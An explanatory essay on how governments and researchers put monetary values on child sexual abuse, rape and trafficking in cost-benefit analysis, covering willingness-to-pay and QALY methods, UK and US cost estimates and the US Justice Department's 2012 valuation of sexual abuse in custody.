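# Putting a monetary value on child sexual abuse, trafficking and other severe harms in cost-benefit reasoning

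## What does it mean to put a monetary value on a severe harm?

Governments, courts and charities sometimes put a monetary value on child sexual abuse, rape and human trafficking. To monetise a harm is to express it as a sum of money although it has no market price. Courts do this to decide what an abuser owes a victim. Governments do it to judge whether preventing abuse is worth the cost, and most of the controversy is about this use. They do so as part of cost-benefit analysis, which means adding up the effects of a policy in money and comparing total benefits with total costs. Economists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can or should monetise sexual abuse.

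Suppose a ministry has £20 million left to spend and can fund only one of two proposals. The first would pay for specialist police and trained school staff, and officials expect it to spare 100 children from sexual abuse. The second would rebuild a set of dangerous road junctions, and officials expect it to prevent eight deaths. Whichever the minister picks, some people will suffer a harm that the other proposal would have prevented, and a minister who refuses to compare the two will still have spent the money on something. When UK government departments propose significant public spending, they must follow the government's manual, *The Green Book* (2026), under which officials look for the option that yields the most social value within a limited budget.

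### How the calculation works

An analyst lists each option's effects on the whole of society, prices as many as possible, and adjusts for inflation. The analyst then discounts, which means counting later benefits for less than earlier ones. The UK rate is 3.5% a year for the first thirty years, but 1.5% for effects on life and health. The choice of rate matters for abuse because it can damage a person's health for decades. A £1,000 benefit thirty years away counts for about £640 at the lower rate and £356 at the higher. Finally, the analyst subtracts costs from benefits. British officials must weigh the result alongside risks, effects that nobody can price, and who gains and who loses.

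Abuse has no market price, unlike the police salaries spent on preventing it. Analysts therefore give crimes a unit cost, which is the sum they assign to one victim or one incident. Part of it covers things that somebody pays for, such as medical care. The rest is the intangible cost, which represents pain, fear and lost quality of life. Analysts can estimate the intangible cost using the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a measure that counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in poor health as less.

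Many of these prices are based on willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a harm. Analysts infer it from behaviour, such as the extra wages that dangerous jobs carry, or ask people in surveys. *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, by the American law professors Posner and Sunstein (2017), defends the measure by arguing that people usually have a good sense of what serves their own interests and have a right to make their own trade-offs. It concedes that ignorance and bias can distort the answers, and that a dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one. British officials can correct for income with a weight. They divide the national median income by the group's median income and raise the result to the power 1.3, so a pound that goes to people on half the median income counts as about £2.46.

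Willingness to accept is the least that people would take in exchange for bearing a harm. For small matters it is usually close to willingness to pay, and the UK government describes its value of travel time as what a traveller would pay for a shorter journey or require for a longer one. For a grave harm the two measures differ widely. A parent can pay no more to protect a child than the parent owns or can borrow. Nothing similar limits what the parent would demand to let the harm happen, and most parents would refuse any sum. An analyst who uses willingness to pay will therefore get a finite figure even where willingness to accept may yield none.

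Economists use these sums to judge policies by the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. For example, a rule that brings some people $50 million and costs others $30 million passes, because the winners could pay the losers $30 million and keep $20 million. In practice they may pay nothing, which is a serious matter when the loser is an abused child.

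### The value of a statistical life

The best-known figure of this kind is the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the standard example, in which 100,000 people would each pay, on average, $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying in the coming year.

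- Expected deaths prevented: 100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1
- Total payment: 100,000 × $100 = $10 million

The value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. Dividing one person's payment by the risk gives the same answer, since $100 ÷ 0.00001 = $10 million.

Nobody in the example knows who would have died or has put a price on that person. The EPA stresses that the figure does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular individual. Analysts cannot get that amount by scaling the figure up, because someone who pays $100 to avoid a tiny risk has not offered $10 million to avoid certain death, or agreed to die for that amount. The UK government calls its version the value of a prevented fatality, says it "is not the value of a life", and does not intend it for emergencies or rescues. The EPA once proposed dropping the word "life" from the name because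 it made the measure sound like a demand that people choose between their money and their lives.

American agencies use figures of about this size. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates as prices and incomes rise, puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The 2025 figure corresponds to paying $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death.

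An analyst could treat sexual violence in the same way and ask what people would pay to remove a small risk of it. Posner and Sunstein note that standard practice would value rape this way, but they say that good data are scarce and doubt that the answer would adequately capture what rape does to a victim's welfare. Valuing harm to children is harder still, because a small child has no income and cannot judge the risk, so the calculation has to use what someone else would pay. Posner and Sunstein cite evidence that parents might pay much more to protect a child from a risk of death than the roughly $90 a typical adult would pay for the same protection. They conclude that the usual value of a statistical life is a lower bound, because it omits what other people would pay on the victim's behalf.

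### What a figure commits its user to

People who argue about pricing abuse often run together four claims:

1. People can compare the harm with the things that money buys.
2. People can measure the harm in money.
3. Money can make up for the harm.
4. Someone may buy the right to inflict the harm.

Someone can accept the claim about comparison and reject all the others. Two things are comparable if someone can rank them as better, worse or equal. Commensurability is a stronger condition, which requires that someone can measure both on one common scale. A minister who funds child protection instead of a new car park has compared the two, but may have no idea how many car parks would matter as much as sparing 100 children from abuse, or may believe that no number would.

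American legislators and judges took roughly this position over "conflict minerals", whose sale finances armed groups in and around Congo. Congress ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission to make companies disclose their use of these minerals. The commission estimated that compliance would cost industry $3 billion to $4 billion at the start and $207 million to $609 million a year afterwards. It gave no figure for the benefits, mainly because it could not tell whether disclosure would reduce the violence. When manufacturers sued, the appeals court upheld the commission's analysis and added that setting lives saved or rapes prevented against dollars would make an "apples-to-bricks comparison". Congress had in effect already decided that the rule was worth its cost, and the judges saw no need to measure costs and benefits in the same unit.

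Posner and Sunstein object that a ranking alone is not enough when officials must decide how strict to be. If a rule is worth $5 billion, they ask, would a slightly more effective one be worth $50 billion? Someone who refuses to measure the benefit has to answer by intuition. This is a good reason to want a measure, though it does not prove that a sound one exists.

Someone can measure a harm in money without believing that money makes up for it. An official may decide that preventing one case of abuse is worth spending up to £200,000 and still believe that no payment would restore the child who suffers it. Even when money does make up for a loss, paying it does not give anyone permission to cause the loss. A thief who returns the money with interest has repaired the damage but still had no right to take it. Cost-benefit analysis must treat harms as measurable in money, at least as a working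 convention, but it need not assume that paying for a harm gives anyone the right to cause it.

The meaning of a sum such as £200,000 also depends on its use. When officials value prevention, they decide how much to spend on lowering a risk to people whom nobody can yet name. No victim receives the £200,000, and no abuser gains anything by it. When a court awards compensation, it orders the abuser, or an institution that failed to stop the abuse, to pay a known victim because of a wrong already done. A fee for abuse would put the abuser in the position of a driver who pays for a parking space, who has done nothing wrong and owes nothing more. Officials who monetise abuse for a budget are not proposing such a fee. Compensation can come to resemble one, however, if an organisation foresees abuse, sets money aside for the claims and carries on as before.

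### The case for a figure, and the objections

The strongest reason to monetise is that decision-makers often treat an effect with no figure as worth nothing. The UK government says that leaving deaths without a value "would effectively treat human safety as having zero value". Posner and Sunstein make the same point about moral concerns, and predict that an agency that leaves them out will regulate too weakly.

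Recent American policy on air pollution shows the danger of leaving harms without a monetary value. In its January 2026 analysis of a rule on gas-fired turbines, the EPA (2026) stopped putting a monetary value on the health benefits of reducing soot and ozone, saying its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It still priced industry's costs and savings, and found that the rule would save operators a net $33.8 million to $87 million by 2032, at a 3% discount rate. Richard Revesz, an environmental lawyer at New York University, argued in GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore when the costs have one. The EPA's press secretary replied that the agency still considers health.

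The omission may have mattered little for the turbine rule, since the EPA expected emissions of nitrogen oxides to change by fewer than 300 tons a year. Other rules involved larger sums. The agency had valued the health benefits of its 2024 soot standard at up to $46 billion by 2032, according to Undark (2026). When the EPA repealed greenhouse gas standards for power plants in September 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* valued the health benefits that Americans would lose at more than double the EPA's estimate of the savings. By that estimate, the repeal is a net loss once health is counted.

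Economists have better data on deaths from pollution than on the effects of abuse, so the EPA's worry about false precision applies even more to abuse. But it is just as tempting to overlook effects that have no figure. A child protection programme's salaries are budgeted to the pound, while the abuse it prevents may be described only in a paragraph of text.

Officials can account for a benefit without pricing it. When assessing defence, the UK government typically compares the costs of different ways to provide peace and security, without putting a price on either. Another method is break-even analysis, which asks how many cases a policy must prevent for its benefits to equal its costs. If preventing one case is valued at £200,000, the ministry's £20 million programme breaks even at 100 cases. Officials can also start with the number of cases they expect to prevent. If they expect the programme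 to prevent 100, it is worth its cost provided that preventing one case is worth at least £200,000. The minister then has to say whether preventing a case is worth that much.

Running the calculation backwards partly answers a complaint Fabian makes in *We should not put a value on human life*, a talk for a Cambridge Union debate. Fabian accepts that analysts can produce such numbers but thinks they should be much more reluctant to use them, because politicians hide behind the numbers and present an ethical choice as a scientific finding. That is harder for a minister who must say in public whether sparing a child from abuse is worth £200,000.

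Critics raise five main objections to putting a monetary value on abuse. The first is that abuse and money cannot be measured on a common scale, and perhaps cannot even be ranked against each other, so any figure is arbitrary. The second is that pricing abuse degrades its victims and dulls the public's sense of how wrong it is. The third is to aggregation, the adding of harms or benefits across different people. On this view, small gains to many people cannot outweigh a grave injury to one. The fourth is that victims may bear an externalised cost, meaning one that falls on people who neither decide on the activity nor profit from it. The fifth is that a child has a right not to be abused, which forbids trading abuse against benefits to others, however large.

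## How are the monetary figures for abuse and trafficking calculated?

Researchers can put a monetary value on abuse in four ways. They can add up the cost of services and the victim's lost earnings, measure the victim's lost health and multiply it by a price, study what juries award, or ask the public what it would pay for prevention. Most recent estimates rely on service costs, lost earnings and lost health.

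### Services and lost earnings

*The economic burden of child sexual abuse in the United States* (Letourneau, Brown and colleagues, 2018) adds up the extra lifetime costs of sexual abuse for an 11-year-old victim, discounted at 3% a year. Eleven is the median age of victims in official records.

| Lifetime cost per surviving victim (2015 dollars) | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|
| Lost earnings | $223,581 | no figure |
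| Health care | $24,239 | $24,239 |
| Deaths by suicide | $20,387 | $35,925 |
| Child welfare services | $8,333 | $8,333 |
| Special education | $3,760 | $3,760 |
| Crimes that victims later commit | $2,434 | $2,434 |
| **Total** | **$282,734** | **$74,691** |
| Lost quality of life, kept out of the total | $41,001 | $38,904 |

Lost earnings make up 79% of the female total. Letourneau and colleagues started from an earlier finding that women with a history of childhood sexual abuse earn 20.3% less than other women. They applied that gap to the median full-time wage for women, $40,742, which gives a loss of $8,271 a year from age 18 to 64.

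The earlier research found no statistically significant effect on men's wages. Letourneau and colleagues treated the effect on men as unknown, left it out, and warned that the male total is probably too low as a result. The lower total for men is therefore not evidence that abuse harms boys less. If earnings were excluded, the male total would be about $15,500 higher than the female total, entirely because of suicide.

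British figures have depended on earnings just as heavily. IICSA's *The impacts of child sexual abuse*, a review for the public inquiry into abuse in England and Wales, cites the children's charity NSPCC's estimate of about £3 billion a year in 2012/13 prices, of which about £2.7 billion was lost labour.

Analysts can check costs of this kind against budgets and payslips. But these costs measure what the economy loses, so the calculation includes no lost earnings for a victim who would never have held a job, however badly the abuse hurt them. A girl's death also gets a lower figure than a boy's, because men earn more on average. Letourneau and colleagues put a death from sexual abuse at $1,128,334 for a girl and $1,482,933 for a boy. The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life for 2012 was $9.1 million, six to eight times as high, because it reflects what people would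 pay for safety rather than what they would have earned.

It is also hard to tell which costs the abuse caused. For special education, Letourneau and colleagues simply subtracted the rate among children with no record of maltreatment (13.7%) from the rate among sexually abused children (19.9%). Other problems in the same homes may explain some of that gap.

Some researchers deliberately count only services and lost earnings. *The economic cost of child maltreatment in the UK* (Conti, Morris and colleagues, 2017) covers the costs of health care, social care, education, criminal justice and lost productivity. The NSPCC, which commissioned the work, says the estimate "does not, and cannot" capture victims' emotional suffering.

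### Putting a price on lost health

Analysts who do want to include the suffering usually turn to QALYs. Reed, Roe and colleagues (2018), in *The economic and social costs of modern slavery*, a report for the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, multiplied four numbers for each kind of harm:

*chance of the harm × share of quality of life lost × duration in years × value of a year in full health*

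Reed and colleagues valued a year in full health at about £70,000. In one of their examples, a minor bruise lowers quality of life by 2.6% for 10.5 days. They estimated that a typical case of sexual exploitation involves 117 such bruises, so the loss is 117 × 2.6% × 10.5 ÷ 365, or about 8.7% of a year, which is worth roughly £6,100. Many of the injuries overlap, and health economists disagree about how to count them. Reed and colleagues counted each one in full, because giving later injuries less weight would imply that they were not as bad as the first.

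Letourneau and colleagues used a simpler method. An earlier study of American adults had found that women lose 1.173 QALYs to childhood sexual abuse and men lose 1.113. They multiplied these losses by about $32,000 per QALY in 2010 prices, the median value in a review of 24 willingness-to-pay studies, and adjusted for inflation to get the roughly $40,000 per victim in the last row of the table. They left this figure out of the total because economists disagree about what a QALY is worth and whether it should be priced at all.

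This $40,000 is low because the value per QALY is less than half the British one, and because the calculation counts losses only from age 19, which leaves out whatever the child suffers before then. Spread over a woman's adult life, a loss of 1.173 QALYs is less than 2% of a year's health each year.

QALYs also miss some of what makes abuse terrible. Health questionnaires can detect depression, pain and injury, but they reflect betrayal by a parent, or having been wronged, only to the extent that these make someone ill.

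The method is very sensitive to its inputs. According to Letourneau and colleagues, the NSPCC's researcher put the cost of services and lost productivity in the UK at £1.6 billion on low assumptions and £3.2 billion on central ones, a factor of two. The estimates for lost quality of life were £0.9 billion and £38 billion, a factor of about forty.

### Jury awards and surveys

American analysts have also used jury awards in civil cases. They subtract the part that repays medical bills and lost wages, and treat the rest as the value of pain and fear. Ted Miller, Mark Cohen and Brian Wiersema did this in a 1996 study of crime victims. Letourneau and colleagues report that the study estimated the cost of child sexual abuse at $125,000 per victim, or about $158,500 in 2015 dollars. Lost productivity made up only about $2,700 of that, compared with $223,581 in the newer estimate for women. The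 two totals are of the same order of magnitude but consist of almost entirely different costs.

Jury awards at least come from people who have heard a victim's evidence in detail. But the victims who sue are unlikely to be typical, because a lawyer has little reason to take a case unless the abuser, or an institution such as a school or church, can pay. Many claims also settle in private. The amount a defendant owes for a past wrong is also a poor guide to how much a government should spend on prevention.

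In surveys, researchers ask people directly what they would pay to reduce the risk of a crime. They then divide the total everyone would pay by the number of cases prevented, as with the value of a statistical life. Mark Cohen, Roland Rust, Sara Steen and Simon Tidd published the best-known survey of this kind in 2004. They asked roughly 1,300 Americans what they would pay for programmes that cut particular crimes by 10%, and calculated values of $237,000 for a rape or sexual assault, $232,000 for an armed robbery and $70,000 for a serious assault.

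A survey can capture harms that no bill records, such as the fear of people who never become victims. But the results suggest that the public regards rape and armed robbery as almost equally bad, which is hard to believe. The typical household offered between $100 and $150 a year whichever crime the interviewer named. When people offer similar amounts for every programme, the rarer crime appears more expensive because the researchers divide the money by fewer cases. The US Justice Department nevertheless drew on both awards and surveys when it priced sexual abuse in prisons.

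### The British estimate for child sexual abuse

In the Home Office's *The economic and social cost of contact child sexual abuse* (2021), Radakin, Scholes and colleagues estimated a cost of at least £10.1 billion, in 2018/19 prices, for children in England and Wales who suffered abuse involving physical contact in the year to March 2019. This is not an annual cost, because it includes lifetime consequences and abuse of the same children in earlier and later years. Adding up the totals for successive years would therefore count many children more than once.

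The Home Office divides the costs of crime into spending in anticipation of crime, the consequences of crime, and the response of police and courts. About half of the £10.1 billion is for physical and emotional harm, and 13% is for lost output, according to NAPAC, a charity for people abused in childhood. Social Care Today's *Child sexual abuse is a ten-billion-pound problem* (2022) lists a further £2 billion for safeguarding, the work of protecting children at risk. The rest includes policing, courts, prisons, health care and support for victims. Radakin and colleagues counted about 113,000 victims, so the average cost is roughly £89,000 per child.

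The half of the estimate that represents harm depends on cautious assumptions, which Giles, Alison and colleagues (2024) set out in *Estimating the economic burden attributable to online only child sexual abuse offenders*. Radakin and colleagues assumed that 25% of victims feel fear for 1.25 years, 9% have depression for one year, and 20% have anxiety or panic attacks for three years. This averages about one year of symptoms per victim. They took these figures from research on fear of crime and victims of violent crime, and left out addiction and eating disorders. The American evidence of poorer health throughout adult life suggests that a year is too short and that the total is at least £10.1 billion.

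Officials have since used a monetary figure for preventing abuse without claiming to know how much abuse a policy would prevent. The Home Office's *Mandatory Reporting Duty for Child Sexual Abuse* (2025) assessed a law that would require teachers, doctors and others to report abuse that they witness or that a child or abuser tells them about. The department expected costs of about £77 million over ten years, mostly in the criminal justice system, and put no monetary value on the benefits, so the assessment shows a net cost.

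The department also calculated that the law would break even if it prevented 775 offences over the ten years, or 1,400 on the highest cost estimate. Dividing the costs by the offences gives a value of about £98,000 for each one prevented. The higher figure is equivalent to 140 offences a year, compared with about 102,000 recorded by police in England and Wales in the year to March 2024. Someone could therefore halve the £98,000 and still think the law likely to cover its costs.

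The Home Office has updated its general estimates of the cost of crime, but not its £10.1 billion estimate for child sexual abuse. In *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020*, Haslam, Acres and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a rape at £48,000, the highest of any crime except homicide. They attributed 47% of the cost of crimes against individuals to physical and emotional harm. They conceded that the approach "may seem reductive" to victims, and warned against treating the unit costs as precise.

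A far larger estimate for child sexual abuse comes from researchers at the University of Bristol, working with women's organisations. Rape Crisis England & Wales' *Lifetime cost of sexual violence revealed* gives a lifetime cost of £148 billion for children abused in England and Wales in a single year, using data to September 2024, and £292 billion for adults. The £148 billion is almost fifteen times the Home Office's total. The Home Office included lifetime consequences, though it assumed that most emotional harm ends within a few years, so Estela Capelas Barbosa, one of the researchers, was not quite fair in saying that earlier estimates looked only at a 12-month window.

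VISION's *Estimating the costs of sexual violence* explains that the researchers behind the larger figure used the records of Rape Crisis clients to estimate how long victims need services, lose income and live with a poorer quality of life. They adjusted the records statistically, but people who seek help from a support centre may well have worse or longer-lasting harm than those who never do, so the figure could be too high. The researchers themselves think it is conservative, partly because they could not include housing costs.

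### Modern slavery and trafficking

In UK law, modern slavery covers human trafficking, servitude and forced labour. Reed and colleagues estimated that it cost £328,720 per victim in 2016/17, or £3.3 billion to £4.3 billion in total for the 10,000 to 13,000 people the Home Office believed were victims. Physical and emotional harm made up 82% of the cost per victim. Lost time and output accounted for £47,040, law enforcement for £7,730 and health services for £910. Reed and colleagues could not estimate the cost of courts and prisons.

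Household crime surveys rarely reach enslaved people, and researchers have ethical reasons not to question victims about trauma. Reed and colleagues therefore asked 17 support workers and four police officers to describe a typical case, though they acknowledged that recent or notable cases could have skewed the answers. They raised the cost of harm by 21% for victims under 18, based on an American study comparing sexual assaults on children and adults.

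The results for different kinds of exploitation are very close, at £318,810 for forced labour and £319,500 for sexual exploitation. Walby, Capelas Barbosa and McManus (2022) argue in *Costing the long-term health harms of trafficking* that the figures therefore fail to show the extra harm of sexual violence. They attribute this to counting harm only during the exploitation and a recovery period of up to five years. This excludes lasting anxiety, depression and use of health services, and they argue that the omission hides the heavier burden on women.

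The detailed figures support their complaint and point to a further cause. The interviewees thought that all victims suffered fear, anxiety and depression, whatever the type of exploitation, and that forced labour and sexual exploitation both typically lasted nine months. The calculation could therefore add little emotional harm for the repeated sexual violence in sexual exploitation, although it added about £30,000 for physical harm. The interviewees also thought alcohol dependency was much more common among victims of forced labour (28% against 5%), which raised the emotional cost of forced labour to £256,940, compared with £229,480 for sexual exploitation. Few people would accept that ranking, which rests on the impressions of 21 professionals.

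Walby and McManus had contributed to *Study on the economic, social and human costs of trafficking* (Walby, Bell and colleagues, 2020), a costing for the European Commission that included long-term harm to mental health without discounting it. The 2022 article gives the cost as €364,474 per victim of trafficking for sexual exploitation and €232,923 per victim of trafficking for labour. When the study came out, Medical Xpress (2020) reported slightly lower amounts, €353,893 and €219,382. Female victims accounted for about €2.2 billion of the total and male victims for €540 million, partly because more victims were women.

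A costing should include long-term harm where it exists, but how much to add is less certain. Walby and her co-authors list the number of years for which victims suffer among the contested and less well evidenced parts of such a costing. Leaving those years out amounts to assuming that the number is zero, which is the least plausible estimate.

The Home Office still refers readers to the 2018 report, but police spending has risen since then. *The economics of modern slavery policing* (2025), by the British anti-slavery charity Unseen, put the cost to UK police forces at about £210 million in 2024, up 141% since 2018.

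### Abuse online

Researchers know least about the cost of online abuse. Rimer and Callaway (2024), in *Costs of online child sexual exploitation and abuse in Australia*, reviewed 136 documents and found only two that estimated the cost of any aspect of online abuse, both about the UK. They identified 73 kinds of cost, 13 of which arise only when abuse has an online element. They found relevant public data for just 10 of the 73, all on justice and child protection, and concluded that nobody could yet reliably estimate the total cost. The Australian estimates they found for child abuse of every kind ranged from $5.8 billion to $17.4 billion over victims' lifetimes.

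The QALY formula also fits online abuse badly because it requires a duration. Rimer and Callaway describe victims who know that images of them may circulate forever and who live with a continuing fear of being recognized. An analyst has no obvious end date for that harm.

Giles and colleagues estimated the cost of abuse that begins and stays online at between £42,000 and £46,000 per victim. They took the Home Office's costs for contact abuse and removed items such as physical injury. They kept the assumptions about fear, depression and anxiety unchanged because no comparable data exist for online victims.

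### Why the estimates differ

The estimates cover different crimes, places and years, so the table is no guide to which harm is worst.

| Estimate | Victims covered | Cost per victim | Total | Treatment of suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letourneau and colleagues | US child sexual abuse, new cases in 2015 | $282,734 female, $74,691 male | $9.3 billion | Left out; would add about $40,000 each |
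| Radakin and colleagues | Contact child sexual abuse, England and Wales, year to March 2019 | about £89,000 | at least £10.1 billion | About half the total |
| VISION | Child sexual abuse, England and Wales, data to September 2024 | not given | £148 billion | Included, over a lifetime |
| Giles and colleagues | Online-only child sexual abuse, England and Wales, published 2024 | £42,030 to £45,815 | £7.4 million to £1.4 billion | Same assumptions as for contact abuse |
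| Haslam and colleagues | Rape, England and Wales, 2019/20 | £48,000 per offence | £7.9 billion | Included, for up to five years |
| Reed and colleagues | UK modern slavery, 2016/17 | £328,720 | £3.3 to £4.3 billion | 82% of the cost per victim |
| Walby and her co-authors | EU trafficking, published 2022 | €364,474 sexual, €232,923 labour | about €2.7 billion | Included, with long-term harm |

The figures vary partly because they use different units. The £48,000 for rape is a cost per offence, while the sums for child abuse and slavery cover everything that happens to one victim, often over months or years.

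Assumptions about severity matter more. Reed and colleagues assumed that every victim of modern slavery suffers depression, while Radakin and colleagues, in the same department, assumed that 9% of sexually abused children do. An elevenfold difference is hard to believe, even though months of captivity may well cause more depression than some cases of abuse. If the two teams had used the same assumptions, the gap between £89,000 and £328,720 would probably be much smaller.

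The national totals depend mostly on how many victims the analyst counts. Letourneau and colleagues counted 40,387 new cases that child protection agencies had confirmed, and called their total a minimum because so many cases never reach an agency. The 1996 American study put the cost per victim much lower than Letourneau and colleagues' figure for girls, but it assumed 185,000 new victims a year. Its annual total was therefore three times as large, at $29.2 billion in 2015 dollars. Giles and colleagues calculated a total of £7.4 million for 162 victims known from police reports and £1.4 billion for 32,948 victims extrapolated from an anonymous survey of adults, using nearly the same cost per victim for both.

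The £10.1 billion figure has the same problem. *The scale and nature of child sexual abuse* (Karsna and Cain, 2026) estimates that at least 500,000 children a year suffer in-person abuse in England and Wales. At £89,000 each, the cost would be about £45 billion. The true cost would be somewhat lower, because police and safeguarding budgets do not grow when researchers raise their estimate of the number of victims.

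Campaigners have made this adjustment for slavery less carefully. The Centre for Social Justice's *Modern slavery* multiplies the Home Office's £328,720 by its own estimate of 100,000 victims and gets £32.9 billion a year. But Reed and colleagues deliberately left out the costs of policing, health care and support for victims whom no agency knows about. The £328,720 also covers a victim's whole period of exploitation, typically two years in domestic servitude, so treating it as a yearly cost counts some people twice. Unseen's *The high price of exploitation* gives an even higher figure of £60 billion.

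A minister choosing between programmes needs to know the cost per victim and how many people each programme would keep from becoming victims. The national total is reported more often but helps little with that choice.

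## What happened when the US government priced sexual abuse in custody?

In 2012 the US Department of Justice assigned a monetary value to the sexual abuse of prisoners. It had written national standards for preventing such abuse, including rules on staffing, training and the screening of new prisoners, and it had to show that the standards were worth their cost. The department published its calculation line by line, along with the objections it received and its replies, so readers can see where each figure came from and how much an objection could change it.

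### Why the department needed a figure

Congress unanimously passed the Prison Rape Elimination Act in 2003. The Act created a commission to recommend standards and told the Attorney General to issue the final version, but barred any standard that would impose "substantial additional costs" compared with what prison authorities already spent. The commission made its recommendations in June 2009, and the Department of Justice hired the consultants Booz Allen Hamilton to estimate what they would cost. According to the department's *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012), the consultants estimated $6.5 billion upfront and $5.3 billion a year afterwards. The department had not asked them to value the benefits.

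The Attorney General then missed the June 2010 legal deadline. Just Detention International, in *The Costs of Prisoner Rape*, blamed the delay largely on the cost study. Stannow and Kaiser (2010), in *Prison Rape*, objected that the department was studying only costs. They considered the subject "far more a legal and moral issue than a financial one", but since costs were already delaying the reform, they wanted the benefits counted too.

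The department had to pass two separate tests, and it priced abuse to meet the first. Under Executive Orders 12866 and 13563, which govern how federal agencies make rules, an agency may adopt a rule only if it reasonably concludes that the benefits justify the costs. It must quantify both as far as it usefully can, though it may also describe values that are hard to measure, such as fairness and human dignity.

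The department did not need to put a price on sexual abuse to apply the Act's limit on costs. It estimated that full compliance nationwide would cost $468.5 million a year, and compared this with the $79.5 billion that American correctional agencies had spent in 2008. The extra cost was 0.6% of that spending, which the department judged not to be substantial. One commenter wanted the department to subtract the benefits first. It refused because most of the benefits would go to prisoners and the public and would not help a prison pay its bills.

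### From a survey and jury awards to a price

The department's first method relied on Mark Cohen's survey of what households would pay to reduce crime. Cohen's value for a rape or sexual assault was $309,585 in 2011 dollars, which the department rounded to $310,000.

Cohen's interviewers had asked people about crime in their own communities, and many Americans might pay less to protect prisoners. The department declined to lower the figure because Congress had passed the Act partly to counter that attitude. One organisation asked it to double the figure because the government has a special duty to people it locks up. The department accepted that this duty might make abuse in custody worse, but found no evidence to support a particular increase. It also made no adjustment for most victims in custody being male.

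Refusing a discount for prisoners was right, but it means that the $310,000 combines what people would pay to protect their neighbours with a moral judgement that prisoners' suffering counts equally. The figure is therefore not an estimate of what the public would pay to prevent rape in prison, which nobody had measured.

The second method started from a study by Ted Miller and colleagues for Minnesota's health department. They used jury awards and settlements from 1980 to 1991 to value victims' suffering. Because the cases that reach court are unusual, they estimated how awards varied with medical bills, lost wages and the victim's age and sex, then used that relationship to predict what a jury would award a typical victim.

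The department adapted each of Miller's cost estimates to custody, tripled it to account for repeated abuse, and adjusted it for inflation since 2005. The main costs for the most serious category of abuse of adults were as follows.

| Cost | Miller's value (2005 dollars) | Adjustment for custody | Final value (2011 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering and lost quality of life | $118,100 | × 1 | $408,069 |
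| Suicide and suicide attempts | $8,200 | × 1.25 | $35,417 |
| Mental health care | $1,400 | × 2 | $9,675 |
| Substance abuse | $2,300 | × 1 | $7,947 |
| Sexually transmitted infections | $1,100 | × 2 | $7,602 |
| Lost work | $2,800 | × 0 | $0 |
| Everything else | $5,200 | various | about $11,900 |
| **Total** | **$139,100** | | **$480,595** |

The first line is $118,100 × 3 × 1.1518, or about $408,000, which is 85% of the total. The department rounded that total to $480,000. The same method gave $675,000 for the most serious abuse of juveniles, mainly because Miller's values for suffering and mental health care were higher for children.

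The department set lost work to zero because, it said, this loss did not apply in prison. But it also noted that at least 95% of prisoners are eventually released, and it listed preventing victims' later difficulty in keeping a job among the benefits it could not price. The omission hardly matters for adults, since Miller's estimate of $2,800 would have added less than $10,000. It could matter more for girls, because the lifetime loss of earnings that Letourneau and colleagues later estimated for female victims is about a third of the department's total value for a juvenile.

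Multiplying by three had a much larger effect. Without it, the adult value would have been about $160,000. The department called the multiplier very conservative, because many victims in custody suffer more than three incidents. But it also tripled the costs for anyone whose abuser had used force or caused an injury, even once, because the most serious category included them. A single forcible assault therefore counted for three times as much as one or two assaults under pressure, although the department had accepted that pressure can do as much psychological damage as force.

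### How objections changed the figures

The Department of Justice had published a first attempt the year before, in its *Initial Regulatory Impact Analysis for Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2011), and invited comments. The categories changed between the two versions, so the rows below match only roughly.

| Kind of abuse | 2011 draft | 2012 final version |
|---|---|---|
| Adults: force, or in the final version also injury or repeated abuse | $200,000 to $300,000 | $310,000 or $480,000 |
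| Adults: pressure without force | $40,000 to $60,000 | $160,000 |
| Adults: sex with staff that the prisoner called "willing" | $375 | $160,000 |
| Adults: unwanted sexual touching | $375 | $600 or $5,200 |
| Juveniles: gravest category | $275,000 to $400,000 | $675,000 |
| Juveniles: sex with staff that the victim called "willing" | $55,000 to $80,000 | $225,000 or $672,000 |
| Juveniles: unwanted sexual touching | $500 | $900 or $7,300 |

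In the draft, the department assumed that abuse through pressure did one-fifth of the harm of abuse through force, reasoning that victims of pressure were less likely to be physically injured. Advocacy groups replied that prisons are coercive, and that a prisoner who owes a debt to someone more powerful may submit because he expects violence if he refuses, even if nobody has threatened him. Commenters added that victims who did not fight back may blame themselves more. The department found no research that measured the difference in psychological harm, and it dropped the one-fifth rule. It then priced abuse through pressure in the same way as abuse through force, except that it left out medical care and the multiplication by three, and arrived at $160,000.

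The largest change was to the value for sex between adult prisoners and staff. All such contact is legally nonconsensual, but the draft had valued it at $375 if the prisoner reported no pressure. The department raised this to $160,000 in the final version because officers can write up prisoners for misconduct, which may make them lose visits or an earlier release, and prisoners cannot move away from the officers. The total for this kind of abuse in adult prisons and jails rose from about $22 million a year to about $5.5 billion, even though a narrower definition had cut the number of victims from 58,900 to 33,100.

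The dollar value rose 400-fold in sixteen months because officials changed their minds about what counts as consent, not because they had new measurements of harm. The final judgement is much better than the first, and publishing the $375 figure gave critics something definite to attack. But the dollar value is not evidence of how bad the abuse is, since a moral argument could change it that much.

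The lowest values were based on Miller's figure of $270 for sexual assaults well short of rape. Commenters called them far too low. One organisation pointed out that someone touched by a stranger in a bar can leave, whereas a prisoner may have to live beside the abuser and may take the touching as a warning of worse to come. For adults, the department doubled the $270 because victims in custody cannot escape, which came to about $600 after inflation. For touching that involved force, injury or at least three incidents, it tripled the $270, tripled it again for repetition and added the cost of medical care, which gave $5,200. It set the juvenile values 40% higher, at $900 and $7,300.

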